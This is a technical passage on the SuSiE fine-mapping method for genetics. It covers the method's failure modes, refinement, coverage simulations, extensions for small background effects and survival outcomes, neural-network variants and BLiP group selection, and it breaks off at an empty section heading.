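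Fitting can also switch off surplus effects by estimating the prior variance W of each effect from the data. The estimate is the value that maximises the average Bayes factor across the variables, weighted by their prior probabilities. With only one candidate variable, Wakefield's formula gives this value as V(z² − 1), or zero if z lies between −1 and 1. With many candidates there is no such simple formula, but the estimate still tends to zero when the residual contains no signal. A prior variance of zero forces the effect to be zero, and the software then leaves it out of the inclusion probabilities.

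The Stephens Lab tutorial shows this happening in a fit of SuSiE-ash, a version that McCreight, Cho and colleagues designed for data with both strong and moderate signals (*SuSiE 2.0*, 2025). The fit began with ten effects, and by the second pass six of their prior variances were zero.

Leaving out these effects matters more when L is large or when someone adds up probabilities over a group of variables. Spector and Janson (2022), in *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming*, extend the formula above to groups by replacing αₗⱼ with the group's total α. They warn that this would produce too many false discoveries if L were 100 and there were only one or two signals. For example, with 1,000 variables and two signals, each of the 98 surplus effects gives a group of ten variables a total α of about 0.01. Together, these effects give the group an inclusion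 probability of 0.63 even when there is no evidence that it contains a signal.

Some analysts use the data to guide their choice of L. The software manual by Wang, Zou and colleagues, *Sum of Single Effects Linear Regression*, includes a routine that doubles L until some of the estimated prior variances reach zero. *Early-stopped aggregation* (2026) fits the model with each number of effects from one to ten and averages the fits up to a stopping point that depends on the data. In *Proteogenomic links to human metabolic diseases*, SuSiE sometimes returned sets that overlapped or contained closely correlated variants, so the researchers tried every L from 2 to 10 and kept the largest value for which this did not happen. Overlap can evidently be more common in real data than in simulations, since Wang and colleagues had seen only one pair of overlapping sets in thousands of simulations.

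The manual also describes a way to fix the arbitrary cut-off in the earlier example, where the 95% set left out two of the 50 identical variables. If the user supplies the correlation matrix, the software can add to each set any variable whose correlation with one of its members is above 0.99.

Even with a suitable L, reporting a separate set for each effect can leave out information that the inclusion probabilities contain. Spector and Janson give an example with L = 4 and four uncorrelated variables, of which the first two have equally strong effects. The first single-effect regression splits its probability evenly between these two. It then subtracts only half of each effect, which leaves another exact tie for the next regression. All four single effects end up with the set {1, 2}, even though both variables have an effect. The purity filter would then discard this set because the two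 variables are uncorrelated. The inclusion probabilities are much closer to the truth, at 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94 for each of the two variables. Spector and Janson acknowledge that exact ties hardly ever occur in real data, but they expect near-ties to be fairly common when there are many effects.

### When the strongest association is a false lead

A harder test for any stepwise method is a variable that has no effect of its own but correlates with several that do. Wang and colleagues picked such a case from their simulations, with 1,000 genetic variants, two of which affect the outcome. The variant with the strongest association has no effect, but it is moderately correlated with both variants that do, and their combined effects make its association stronger than either of theirs.

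Forward selection would choose the misleading variant first and keep it. After one pass, IBSS has a credible set that contains the misleading variant and neither of the two variants with real effects. After ten passes, it has two credible sets, each containing one of these, and the misleading variant is in neither set. The first set contains three variants and has a purity of 0.85. The second contains 37 variants, all with small inclusion probabilities, and has a purity of 0.97.

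A smaller example shows how the correction happens. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have coefficients of 1 and 0.9, while x₃ has no effect but correlates at 0.6 with each of them. All three have variance 1, and the sample is so large that noise is negligible. Regressing y on each variable alone gives 1 for x₁, 0.9 for x₂ and 0.6 × 1.9 = 1.14 for x₃, so IBSS assigns the first effect to x₃. The second and third effects then pick up what is left of the effects of x₁ and x₂. When IBSS returns to the first effect, it subtracts these new estimates from y, so less remains for x₃ to explain. Each pass multiplies the coefficient of x₃ by 0.72.

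| Pass | Coefficient of x₃ (true value 0) | Coefficient of x₁ (true value 1) | Coefficient of x₂ (true value 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

The table assumes L = 3, but the algorithm also recovers with L = 2. The first effect again starts on x₃, and the second goes to x₁. As the coefficient of x₁ grows, less remains for x₃ to explain. On the third pass, x₂ fits the residual slightly better than x₃, with a coefficient of 0.90 against 0.88. The first effect then moves to x₂, the second captures the whole effect of x₁, and both coefficients are correct.

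### Effects that hide each other

IBSS changes one effect at a time, so it can fail when an improvement requires two changes at once. Wang and colleagues constructed an example from change point detection, where the data are a series of noisy measurements whose average level occasionally jumps. To turn this into a regression, they gave each possible jump time its own variable, which is 0 up to that time and 1 afterwards. A non-zero coefficient then means the level jumps at that time.

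In the example, the level jumps and soon afterwards returns to where it was. A model with both jumps fits well, but a model with only one fits worse than a model with none, because it leaves the level wrong for the rest of the series. Starting from zero effects, IBSS therefore never adds a first jump and reports no change points, with the objective F ending at −181.8. When Wang and colleagues started the algorithm from the two true change points instead, it kept them, returned a credible set for each, and reached an F of −148.2. So the model and the variational approximation could represent the right answer, and F was higher there, but the algorithm could not reach it from its usual starting point.

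Strongly correlated variables with opposite effects create the same difficulty in any regression. If two variables with variance 1 have coefficients b and −b and a correlation of r, regressing y on the first alone gives an expected coefficient of b(1 − r). At r = 0.99, this is 1% of the coefficient expected when both variables are in the model. In a less extreme case, from the tutorial's simulation with 23 causal variants, the variant with the largest true effect had a z-score of −0.4 when analysed alone, and none of standard SuSiE's five sets contained it.

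Zou and colleagues proposed a refinement procedure for fits that get stuck. Stephens Lab's *susie refine* sets out the steps:

1. Run IBSS until it converges, and note the credible sets.
2. For each set in turn, give its variables a prior probability of zero and fit the model again. This forces the algorithm to find another explanation for the data.
3. Restore the original prior probabilities and run IBSS once more, starting from the fit in step 2.
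4. If the best of these new fits has a higher F than the original, keep it and repeat from step 2. Otherwise stop.

Zou and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on 50,000 people and 1,001 variants. Two moderately correlated variants had opposite effects that partly cancelled. Ordinary IBSS returned three credible sets, one containing one of the causal variants and two containing neither. Refinement raised F by 19.06 and left two sets, each with one of the causal variants. Zou and colleagues describe such failures as uncommon in their simulations, but frequent enough that refinement noticeably improved the overall results.

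Refinement multiplies the number of fits and takes longer when there are more sets. Across 600 simulated datasets, it raised the average running time from 1.3 to 5.5 seconds. It is off by default in the software. Zou and colleagues stress that it is a heuristic with no guarantee. Refinement cannot help in the change-point example, because it works by excluding the sets found in the first run, which in this case found none.

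The remaining option is to start the algorithm from a different point. Wang and colleagues suggest starting from a lasso solution. Callahan and Zhu run the model many times under settings that encourage exploration, and combine the results. When runs end at different solutions, F can be used to compare them, but not to detect a better solution that no run reached.

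## How credible sets perform in genetics

A 95% credible set should contain an effect variable 95% of the time. But SuSiE computes its probabilities with an approximation and sometimes stops at a poor solution, so the actual rate needs checking. Checking it directly requires data with known true effects, which in practice means simulated data.

### Coverage and power when the model is right

Wang and colleagues based their main simulations on the real genotypes of 574 people, so the correlations between variants were realistic. Around the 150 genes they chose, a typical variant had eight others correlated with it above 0.9 and one above 0.99, and some variants had hundreds of close correlates. For each dataset of 1,000 variants, they picked between one and five at random, drew their effects from a normal distribution, and added enough noise for the variants to explain 5%, 10%, 20% or 40%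 of the variation in the outcome. This produced 6,000 datasets.

They compared SuSiE with two other methods that report groups of variants. DAP-G is a Bayesian method that searches for the best combinations of variants and uses heuristic rules to cluster interchangeable ones. Hierarchical testing arranges the variants in a tree, tests progressively smaller branches, and reports the smallest ones that are still significant. In the table, coverage is the share of reported sets that contain an effect variable, and power is the share of effect variables that appear in a reported set. Each cell lists results for SuSiE, DAP-G and hierarchical testing, in that order.

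| Number of effects | Coverage | Power | Median set size | Average r² within a set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.99 / 0.89 / 0.97 | 3 / 3 / 8 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.95 / 0.92 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 0.60 / 0.55 | 4 / 5 / 20 | 0.99 / 0.97 / 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.93 / 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.52 / 0.49 / 0.39 | 6 / 7 / 34 | 0.98 / 0.96 / 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.92 / 0.89 / 0.95 | 0.45 / 0.40 / 0.29 | 6 / 8 / 37 | 0.98 / 0.95 / 0.60 |
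| 5 | 0.90 / 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.37 / 0.32 / 0.24 | 7 / 9 / 54 | 0.97 / 0.95 / 0.56 |

As the number of effects rises to five, SuSiE's coverage falls from 0.98 to 0.90, so one reported set in ten is false, twice the rate that a 95% level implies. Power falls much further, from 0.99 to 0.37, mainly because the variants together explain a fixed share of the variation in the outcome, so each effect is weaker when there are more. With 574 people, one variant that explains 5% of the variation has an expected z-score of about 5.5. If five uncorrelated variants split that 5% equally, the expected z-score of each is only about 2.5. The simulated effects also vary in size, so some are weaker still.

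The purity filter discards the diffuse sets that such weak signals produce. This lowers power but does not affect coverage, which is calculated only from reported sets. SuSiE still finds more effects in total when more exist, averaging about 1.9 out of five.

Hierarchical testing kept its coverage near 0.95, partly because Wang and colleagues chose its significance level to achieve this, but its sets were far larger. They attribute the larger sets partly to the tree the method uses to group variants. If variants 2 and 3 share a branch, the method has to report {1, 2, 3} even when the data support exactly {1, 2}.

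Wang and colleagues also compared SuSiE's inclusion probabilities with those of DAP-G and two other Bayesian programs, FINEMAP and CAVIAR. The methods mostly agreed, with correlations of at least 0.94 within each dataset. SuSiE was the fastest. With three effects, it took 0.6 seconds on average, against 3 seconds for DAP-G, 23 for FINEMAP and 48 minutes for CAVIAR, which tries every combination.

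These simulations closely match SuSiE's assumptions. Effects are linear, the noise is normal, every causal variant is in the data, and all other variants have an effect of exactly zero. The results therefore show how well the method works when its assumptions hold.

### An application to splicing

Cells splice the RNA copy of a gene by cutting out stretches called introns. Genetic variants can change which stretches they cut. Wang and colleagues looked for such variants in cell lines from 87 Yoruba people. They ran SuSiE separately on each of 77,345 introns, with about 600 nearby variants per intron.

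SuSiE found 2,652 credible sets in 2,496 introns. Of these, 457 sets contained a single variant and 239 contained two. The median set had seven variants, and the median purity was 0.94. Most introns with a set had only one, but 156 sets were additional signals that an analysis limited to one signal per intron would have missed.

The true causal variants are unknown here, so coverage cannot be measured. Both the first and the additional signals were more common than expected in DNA regions that regulate genes, which suggests that many are real. However, more than 5% of the 2,652 sets could be false despite the 95% level, because single-effect regression assumes that an effect exists. Many of the 77,345 introns may have had none, and any set reported for such an intron is false, whatever its stated probability.

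### How small effects add up to a false signal

Many traits depend on a few variants with large effects and a great many with small ones. SuSiE has no place for the small effects, and they can mislead it. If all variables have variance 1, regressing the outcome on variable j alone gives an expected coefficient of

rⱼ₁b₁ + rⱼ₂b₂ + … + rⱼₚbₚ

where rⱼₖ is the correlation between variables j and k. Even if bⱼ is zero, the other terms can add up to a substantial coefficient. Stephens Lab calls the result a synthetic association.

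The tutorial example mentioned earlier, in which four of SuSiE's five credible sets were false, contains several of these. It has 1,000 simulated people and 23 causal variants: three with large effects, five with moderate effects and 15 with small ones. One false set centres on variant 2716, which has no effect but a z-score of 3.89. These are the largest contributions to its coefficient:

| Causal variant | True effect | Correlation with variant 2716 | Contribution |
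|---|---|---|---|
| 2714 | −0.27 | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| 2903 | 0.04 | 0.80 | +0.03 |
| 2939 | −0.17 | −0.16 | +0.03 |
| 3565 | −0.18 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| 2943 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| 3410 | −0.08 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

Only one of these six correlations is strong. But a variant with a negative correlation and a negative effect contributes positively, so four of the six variants raise the coefficient by more than the other two lower it.

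IBSS can correct a false lead if the variants behind it are strong enough to be assigned their own single effects, as x₁ and x₂ were in the earlier example. Here most of them are too weak or are masked by neighbouring variants, so IBSS still attributes the signal to variant 2716. A larger sample helps only once the effects behind the synthetic association become detectable individually. Until then, its z-score grows with the square root of the sample size, just as that of a real association does.

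### Testing confidence without knowing the truth

In *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects*, Cui, Elzur and colleagues (2024) checked whether SuSiE's confident findings hold up when more data become available. They used ten traits, including height and cholesterol, measured in about 366,000 people in the UK Biobank. They ran SuSiE on a random 100,000 of these people, noted every variant with an inclusion probability above 0.9, and looked up the same variants in an analysis of the full sample. The replication failure rate is the share of these variants whose probability fell below 0.1 in the full sample.

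For SuSiE the rate was 15%, although the inclusion probabilities implied that only 1.8% of these variants should be non-causal. FINEMAP did little better, at 12% against an expected 2.0%. In simulations that met the methods' assumptions, the observed and expected rates agreed closely.

A variant that fails to replicate may still be causal, since the analysis of the full sample can also be wrong. Cui and colleagues therefore checked where the variants lie in the genome. Those that failed to replicate were less likely to be in coding or regulatory DNA than those that replicated, which suggests that many were not causal. But they were more likely to be there than variants in general, so some were probably causal.

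Cui and colleagues then simulated traits in about 150,000 people to find out what made the probabilities unreliable. The problem appeared when many variants had small effects, but not when they removed some causal variants from the data, added errors to the genotypes or used realistic effect sizes. In one setting, small effects were spread over 1% of variants and accounted for 75% of the trait's heritability, the share of variation that genetic differences explain. Only about 80% of the variants with an inclusion probability of at least 0.9 were causal, when about 97% should have been. The other 20% had no effect at all, since variants with small effects were counted as causal.

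Missing data can be more harmful when researchers combine studies that did not all measure the same variants. *FINEMAP-miss* (2025) simulated such meta-analyses and found that FINEMAP produced many false positives unless the missing statistics were first estimated from correlated variants. When these estimates were suitably scaled, both FINEMAP and SuSiE performed well at a sample size of 200,000, and their credible sets captured at least 90% of the causal variants.

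### Adding a background of small effects

Cui and colleagues extended SuSiE to allow for small effects. Their version, SuSiE-inf, uses the model

y = X(β + α) + e

where X is the matrix of variants. The vector β is a sum of single effects, as in SuSiE. The vector α gives every variant an additional small effect, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². If τ² is zero, the model is ordinary SuSiE.

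SuSiE-inf doesn't try to estimate each of the small effects. It treats their total, Xα, as extra noise, which is correlated between people with similar genotypes. The covariance matrix of all the noise is then

σ²I + τ²XXᵀ

where σ² is the variance of the ordinary noise and I is the identity matrix. The algorithm runs the single-effect regressions with this noise in place of independent noise, re-estimates σ² and τ² in each iteration, and repeats until the results settle.

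The extra noise is greatest in patterns of variation that many variants share. If the variants are standardised, these patterns can be described by the principal components of their correlation matrix. A component with eigenvalue λ has noise variance σ² + nτ²λ, where n is the sample size and λ is large for patterns common to many variants. If nτ² is a tenth of σ², a component with λ = 100 has 11 times the ordinary noise variance, while one with λ = 0.1 has only 1% more. Synthetic associations that depend on widely shared patterns therefore lose most of their apparent evidence. Two variants correlated at 0.99 differ mainly in components with small λ, so the evidence for distinguishing them is almost unaffected.

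In the UK Biobank data, SuSiE-inf had a substantially lower replication failure rate than SuSiE, though still higher than in ideal simulations. Variants that scored above 0.9 only under SuSiE-inf were also more often in coding or regulatory DNA than variants that scored above 0.9 only under SuSiE. Genetic scores built from SuSiE-inf's sparse effects explained nearly ten times as much variation as those built from SuSiE's in groups of people left out of the analysis.

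The drawback of modelling a background of small effects is that it produces fewer findings. SuSiE-inf produced 42% fewer credible sets than SuSiE, and 36% fewer with under ten variants. Adding the background to both SuSiE and FINEMAP reduced the number of variants with a probability above 0.9 by 16%, and the number that also replicated by 11%, so some of the lost findings were probably real. SuSiE-inf was also less reliable than SuSiE in simulations where ancestry differences affected the trait and an ordinary regression did not correct for them. This problem did not arise when Cui and colleagues used a mixed model, as they did for the real data.

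In the Stephens Lab example, SuSiE-inf returned a single credible set, which correctly contained the masked variant with the largest true effect. Ordinary SuSiE had missed that variant. But SuSiE-inf missed the one true signal that ordinary SuSiE had found, and lowering the level of the sets from 95% to 50% did not recover it.

SuSiE-ash, the version by McCreight and colleagues, is meant as a compromise. SuSiE-inf assumes that every variant has a background effect of similar size. SuSiE-ash learns the distribution of these effects from the data, so most can be zero while a few are moderately large. During fitting, it alternates between updating the single effects and estimating the background effects. In the example, it estimated that about 99% of the variants had no background effect, which is close to the truth.

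It returned three credible sets, each containing a causal variant, but missed the strongest causal variant. The variant with the highest inclusion probability was not causal in any of these sets, or in ordinary SuSiE's only correct set, so keeping only the top variant from each would have discarded the causal ones.

SuSiE's developers use this one dataset to demonstrate their own method. In broader tests, McCreight and colleagues report that SuSiE-ash lowers the false discovery rate by a factor of 1.5 to 3 without losing power. Wu, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants* for analysing the whole genome together, because methods that analyse one region at a time do not use information from the rest of the genome about the trait's genetic architecture.

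### Independent comparisons

Almost all fine-mapping methods are based on multiple regression (Li and Zhou, 2025, *Towards improved fine-mapping of candidate causal variants*), but they make different assumptions about effect sizes. Which method performs best in a simulation therefore depends partly on the simulated effects.

Kollipara and colleagues tested 13 methods on simulated data with 200 observations and 1,000 variables. They used the F-score, which combines the share of selections that are correct with the share of effects found and equals 1 for a perfect result. With ten effects and correlated variables, SuSiE scored 0.96, slightly behind three Bayesian methods that scored about 1.0. When the noise had occasional extreme values, SuSiE's score fell to 0.70 and the best method scored 0.86.

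SuSiE found none of the effects in two other scenarios, one with ten effects of mixed sizes and one with thirty. The other methods also did badly, with best scores of 0.24 and 0.27. The result with ten effects is puzzling because some coefficients were as large as the standard deviation of the noise, and effects that large should be easy to detect with 200 observations.

This benchmark does not test SuSiE's main strength. By design, the correlations never exceeded 0.8, so there were no near-duplicates, and Kollipara and colleagues selected individual variables by their inclusion probabilities rather than using credible sets.

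Simulations can also avoid difficult correlations by placing the causal variants far apart. *Variational Bayes for Variable Selection with Adaptive Sharing across Populations and Responses* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this when testing extensions of SuSiE to several populations and traits. One extension, MultiSuSiE, scored poorly when the populations shared no causal variants, partly because the test applied MultiSuSiE's single list of selected variants to every population.

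The comparison least favourable to SuSiE uses real genotypes and weak effects. Doulabe, Charest and Lakhal-Chaieb (2026), in *Exact association-test distributions for prior-informed stepwise SNP prioritization*, simulated five causal variants in each of 30 genomic regions. Because correlated variants are hard to separate, they counted how many of the five clusters with a causal variant each method found. With 373 people and no prior information about the variants, SuSiE found 0.89 clusters on average, while their own stepwise methods found 1.27 to 1.28. With prior information that favoured the causal variants, SuSiE found 0.98 and the stepwise methods 1.43 to 1.51.

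The effects in this test were barely detectable. Doulabe and colleagues set them so that a test of a single causal variant would reach a p-value of 0.05 only 60% of the time, which corresponds to an expected z-score of about 2.2. SuSiE is designed to report a set only when the evidence can support one, so someone who wants a fixed number of leads to follow up may prefer a stepwise method here, even if most of its choices are wrong.

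Doulabe and colleagues also analysed real data on 100 genes with strong signals. Each method chose five variants per gene in 373 Europeans, and a choice counted as supported if it was an associated variant in 89 Yoruba people or correlated with one. Without prior information, 71% of SuSiE's choices were supported, compared with 78% for the better group of stepwise methods and about 31% to 33% for the other group. Deliberately misleading prior information lowered the better stepwise group's share to about 56% but left SuSiE's at 71%.

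## Credible sets without linear regression

The comparisons so far mostly concern outcomes that change by a fixed amount with each extra unit of a variable. Many outcomes do not follow this pattern. Some are binary, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a language model refuses a request. In other cases, a variant may affect the outcome only in people who carry two copies of it. Whether SuSiE can handle these cases depends on which of its steps rely on the linear model.

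### Where the method uses linearity

The formula for α in single-effect regression needs one Bayes factor per variable, which can come from any model that gives the probability of the outcomes from a single variable, not just linear regression. Building a credible set then requires only the values of α, and checking its purity requires only the correlations between columns. As long as exactly one variable has an effect, an analyst can switch to logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes, or to Poisson regression for counts, without changing anything else.

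The building block can also involve more than one column. *Computationally efficient segmentation for non-stationary time series with oscillatory patterns* (2026) selects columns in pairs, with a separate coefficient for each column. This suits an oscillation of unknown phase, for instance, which is a weighted sum of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency and so generally needs both. The noise is still normal, so the Bayes factor keeps its exact formula and IBSS works as before. A pair of columns could also capture any effect of a single genetic variant. People carry zero, one or two copies, so the number of copies and an indicator for exactly one copy, together with a constant, can reproduce any three averages.

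Combining several effects is harder, because IBSS subtracts the expected contribution of the other effects from y. Let m be the contribution of the effect being updated and s the total contribution of the others. With normal noise of variance σ², the log-probability of an observation is, up to a constant,

−(y − m − s)²/(2σ²)

Multiplying this out gives only one term that contains both m and s, −ms/σ². This term is proportional to s, so averaging over the uncertainty in s replaces s with its expected value. Subtracting that expected value from y is therefore exactly right, provided that the approximation treats the effects as independent. The argument requires the contributions to add up and the noise to be normal, but m does not have to be a straight-line function of a variable.

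In many other models the contributions add up inside an exponential, so an algorithm that uses only the expected contribution of the other effects gets a different answer from one that averages over the possibilities. Suppose the other effects contribute either 0 or 2 to the logarithm of a person's risk, with equal probability. Their expected contribution is 1, which multiplies the risk by e¹, or about 2.7. But the two possible multipliers are 1 and about 7.4, and their average is about 4.2.

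### Single effects in a survival model

Yang and colleagues met this difficulty when they extended SuSiE to the age at which people develop a disease. If someone is still healthy at 60 when the study ends, it is unknown when, or whether, they will develop the disease. This is called censoring, and it leaves no complete outcome to subtract anything from.

The standard tool is the Cox proportional hazards model. A person's hazard at age t is the rate at which new diagnoses occur at that age among people not yet diagnosed. The model is

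λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(b₁xᵢ₁ + b₂xᵢ₂ + … + bₚxᵢₚ)

where λ₀(t) is a baseline hazard that everyone shares and i labels the person. A coefficient of 0.1 means that each copy of a variant multiplies the hazard by e^0.1, or about 1.11, at every age.

Cox's method estimates the coefficients without knowing the baseline. For each diagnosis, it calculates the probability that, among everyone still undiagnosed and under observation at that age, the diagnosis would fall on the person who received it. The baseline cancels from this probability because it multiplies every hazard equally. If only two people remain and one has twice the hazard of the other, the probability for the person with the higher hazard is 2/3. The product of these probabilities over all diagnoses is the partial likelihood, ℓ(b).

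To fit one effect while allowing for the others, Yang and colleagues put the expected contribution of the others inside the exponential as a fixed number for each person, called an offset:

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(bxᵢ + cᵢ)

The offset cᵢ does the job of the residual in ordinary IBSS. Their algorithm, generalised iterative Bayesian stepwise selection (gIBSS), starts with all effects and offsets at zero and then repeats these steps for each effect:

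1. Remove the effect's own current contribution from the offsets.
2. Fit a Cox regression to each variable alone, with the offsets held fixed, and compute its Bayes factor.
3. Turn the Bayes factors into values of α, and re-estimate the prior variance W.
4. Multiply each α by the estimated coefficient for that variable, and add the resulting contribution back to the offsets.

The Bayes factor in step 2 is the average of ℓ(b) over the prior on b, divided by ℓ(0). It has no exact formula, so Yang and colleagues use a Laplace approximation, which treats ℓ as a normal curve around its peak b̂. With z, V and W as in Wakefield's formula, their result simplifies to

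BF ≈ [ℓ(b̂)/ℓ(0)] × √(V/(V + W)) × exp[−(z²/2) × V/(V + W)]

Replacing the ratio ℓ(b̂)/ℓ(0) with exp(z²/2) gives Wakefield's own formula. The two expressions are equal in linear regression with known noise variance, but not in general in a Cox model. Computing the actual ratio takes hardly any extra work. Yang and colleagues checked both versions against precise numerical integration in simulated studies of 500,000 people. The Laplace version was very accurate however many people were censored, while Wakefield's tended to give values that were too large.

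### What the guarantee was worth

IBSS steadily improves an objective, the evidence lower bound F, but Yang and colleagues could not prove that gIBSS does the same. They also could not guarantee that gIBSS converges, although it generally did in practice. They describe it as a heuristic and rely on simulations to justify it.

The loss matters in practice because refinement and the choice between runs from different starting points both depend on comparing values of F. Someone with two conflicting gIBSS fits has no F values to compare. gIBSS still treats exact duplicates equally, because they have identical Bayes factors in any one-variable model.

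There is also reason to expect the error from using expected contributions to be small in fine-mapping. If a credible set contains near copies, each person's contribution hardly depends on which copy is the cause, and a large sample also gives a precise estimate of the effect size. The possible contributions then lie close to their average. The error should be larger when an effect is spread over weakly correlated variables, as it often is early in the fitting.

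Yang and colleagues tested the method on real genotypes with simulated ages of diagnosis. They created 400 datasets with 574 people and 240 with 50,000 people. Each dataset had 1,000 variants, at most three of which had an effect. The credible sets reached the target coverage of 95% or came very close across different numbers of effects and levels of censoring.

The inclusion probabilities were less reliable. In the larger datasets, only 84% of the variants with a probability of at least 0.95 were causal, so the method was still overconfident. For every other method tested, the figure was at most 35%. The worst was survival.svb, a variational method that gave nearly all variants probabilities close to 0 or 1. About 98% of the variants it gave a probability above 0.95 had no effect. This resembles the false certainty that arises when an approximation treats correlated variables as independent.

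A faster method runs the Cox regressions only once and passes their estimates to the version of SuSiE that works from summary statistics. It took 218 seconds on average in the larger datasets, compared with about two hours for gIBSS, but the coverage of its credible sets fell as low as 0.6 in some settings. A linear approximation to a nonlinear model can therefore produce credible sets that look normal but miss the causal variable far more often than their stated coverage implies.

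### Fourteen signals for asthma

Yang and colleagues then applied gIBSS to age at asthma diagnosis in the UK Biobank, in eight regions previously linked to the disease. In one region with 1,651 variants, fitting ten effects required 16,510 Cox regressions per pass, each on 268,829 people. This took about six hours on one processor and just over one hour on ten.

The analysis produced 14 credible sets, so some regions hold more than one signal. Six sets contained a variant with an inclusion probability above 0.5. Four of the 14 sets show how little the strength of an association reveals about how precisely the data locate its cause:

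| Region | Variants in the set | Purity | p-value of the top variant | Inclusion probability of the top variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1q21.3 | 1 | – | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | above 0.99 |
| 10p14 | 2 | 0.970 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.77 |
| 17q12 | 8 | 0.999 | 2 × 10⁻⁸⁵ | 0.19 |
| 2q12.1 | 61 | 0.992 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The set at 17q12 has by far the strongest association, but its eight variants are so alike that none stands out. Any search for strong associations would have missed the set at 2q12.1. When Yang and colleagues repeated the association tests with the region's leading variant as a covariate, the p-values in that set became much smaller, as expected if one real effect had been masking another.

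Biological evidence supports some of the results. The variant at 1q21.3 cuts short the protein made by the gene *FLG*, and doctors already regard it as harmful. Another variant in that region has an inclusion probability of 0.93, but it is correlated with a different mutation that disables *FLG*, so it may only be a proxy for that mutation. Three of the remaining four candidates lie in a stretch of DNA that regulates *GATA3*, a gene about a million DNA letters away. An earlier analysis with ordinary SuSiE gave only three of the six variants an inclusion probability above 0.5 and left two of the six out of its credible sets.

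### Networks that each use one variable

The Cox model still assumes that each copy of a variant multiplies the hazard by the same factor. *Variable selection via the sum of single effect neural networks* drops assumptions of this kind by replacing every straight-line effect with a Bayesian neural network, in which probability distributions describe what is unknown. Cheng, Ramachandran and Crawford published a fuller version in 2022 as an ensemble of single-effect neural networks. For a continuous outcome, the idea amounts to

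y = f₁(x at position j₁) + f₂(x at position j₂) + … + f_L(x at position j_L) + e

Each function f is a network that learns its own curve, and each position j is unknown, as in SuSiE. Each network therefore has, for every variable, a probability that it uses that variable. These probabilities serve as α, and credible sets and inclusion probabilities follow from them as before.

Training uses variational inference with several relaxations. A relaxation replaces an all-or-nothing choice with a smooth one, such as weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so that gradients can adjust it gradually. The method handles both continuous and categorical outcomes. Because its probabilities come from training rather than exact Bayes factors, it does not automatically treat identical columns equally.

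The benefit is clearest for a variant that affects a trait only in people who carry exactly one copy. Suppose one copy raises the trait by 1, and a quarter of people carry none, half carry one and a quarter carry two. People with no copies and people with two have the same average trait value, so the best-fitting line is flat. The expected z-score in a linear analysis is therefore zero however large the sample, and SuSiE has no linear signal to detect. A network that takes the number of copies as input can learn that the trait is higher in people with one copy.

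A sum of such networks can represent a nonlinear effect of each feature, but because it only adds these effects, it cannot represent an interaction. Suppose an outcome occurs when exactly one of two independent features is active, and each is active half the time. Knowing whether one feature is active leaves the probability of the outcome at 0.5, so no curve in that feature alone helps predict the outcome, and neither does a sum of two such curves.

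*Variable selection via the sum of single effect neural networks* found the method competitive at selecting variables in simulations, and also tried it on genetic data from mice. The analyst trains these networks from scratch on the measured variables and outcomes. If applied to recordings from an existing language model, the method would fit new functions to them without using the language model's own weights, and the fitted curves need not match anything the language model computes.

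### Choosing groups from any posterior

SuSiE both approximates a posterior and turns it into credible sets. Spector and Janson's method, Bayesian linear programming (BLiP), does only the second step. It takes a posterior from any source and chooses which groups of variables to report.

The input can be a list of samples from the posterior, where each sample is one possible combination of effect variables. The share of samples in which at least one member of a group G has an effect estimates p_G, the probability that the group contains a signal. Spector and Janson also allow a broader definition of a signal than a linear coefficient, under which a variable counts if the outcome still depends on it once all the other variables are known. The interaction above would qualify, provided the model behind the posterior can represent it.

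Small groups are more informative, so each group has a weight w(G), by default 1 divided by its size. Let x_G be 1 if the analyst reports group G and 0 otherwise, and let q be the largest acceptable share of false groups. The problem is then to

maximise Σ p_G w(G) x_G

subject to Σ (1 − p_G − q) x_G ≤ 0

with no variable in more than one reported group. The sums run over all candidate groups. The inequality is a rearranged limit on the false discovery rate: the expected number of false groups, Σ (1 − p_G) x_G, may be at most q times the number reported.

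In the toy example, {1, 2} and {3, 4} each have a probability of 1, and each variable on its own has 0.5. With q = 0.05, BLiP reports the same two sets as SuSiE. The two methods differ in the case where all four single effects settled on {1, 2}, although both variables had effects. Each variable's inclusion probability was 0.94 there, so with q = 0.1 BLiP would report {1} and {2} as separate findings.

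A third example shows how the error limit works across groups. Suppose the probabilities are 0.80 for {1}, 0.18 for {2}, 0.98 for {1, 2} and 0.99 for {3}, with q = 0.1. A later version of the data adds variable 4, whose effect is certain.

| Reported groups | Expected share of false groups | Score | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {3} | 10.5% | 1.79 | No |
| {1, 2}, {3} | 1.5% | 1.48 | Yes |
| {1}, {3}, {4} | 7.0% | 2.79 | Yes |
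| {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | 1.0% | 2.48 | Yes |

Without variable 4, BLiP reports {1, 2}. With variable 4, it reports {1} instead, although the evidence about variable 1 has not changed, because reporting a certain finding allows BLiP to also report a doubtful one. Anyone who plans an experiment on variable 1 should know that its probability is only 0.80. Spector and Janson offer a stricter version that reports a group only if its p_G is at least 1 − q. Another version limits the probability of making any false discovery.

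Checking every combination of groups would take too long, so BLiP first lets each x_G take any value between 0 and 1. The task then becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Nearly all the values come out as exactly 0 or 1, and a small second optimisation sets the rest to 0 or 1. The analyst has to supply the candidate groups, for example all runs of neighbouring variants up to some length, or the clusters that many clustering methods produce. BLiP can search hundreds of millions of candidate groups.

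### How BLiP compares with SuSiE

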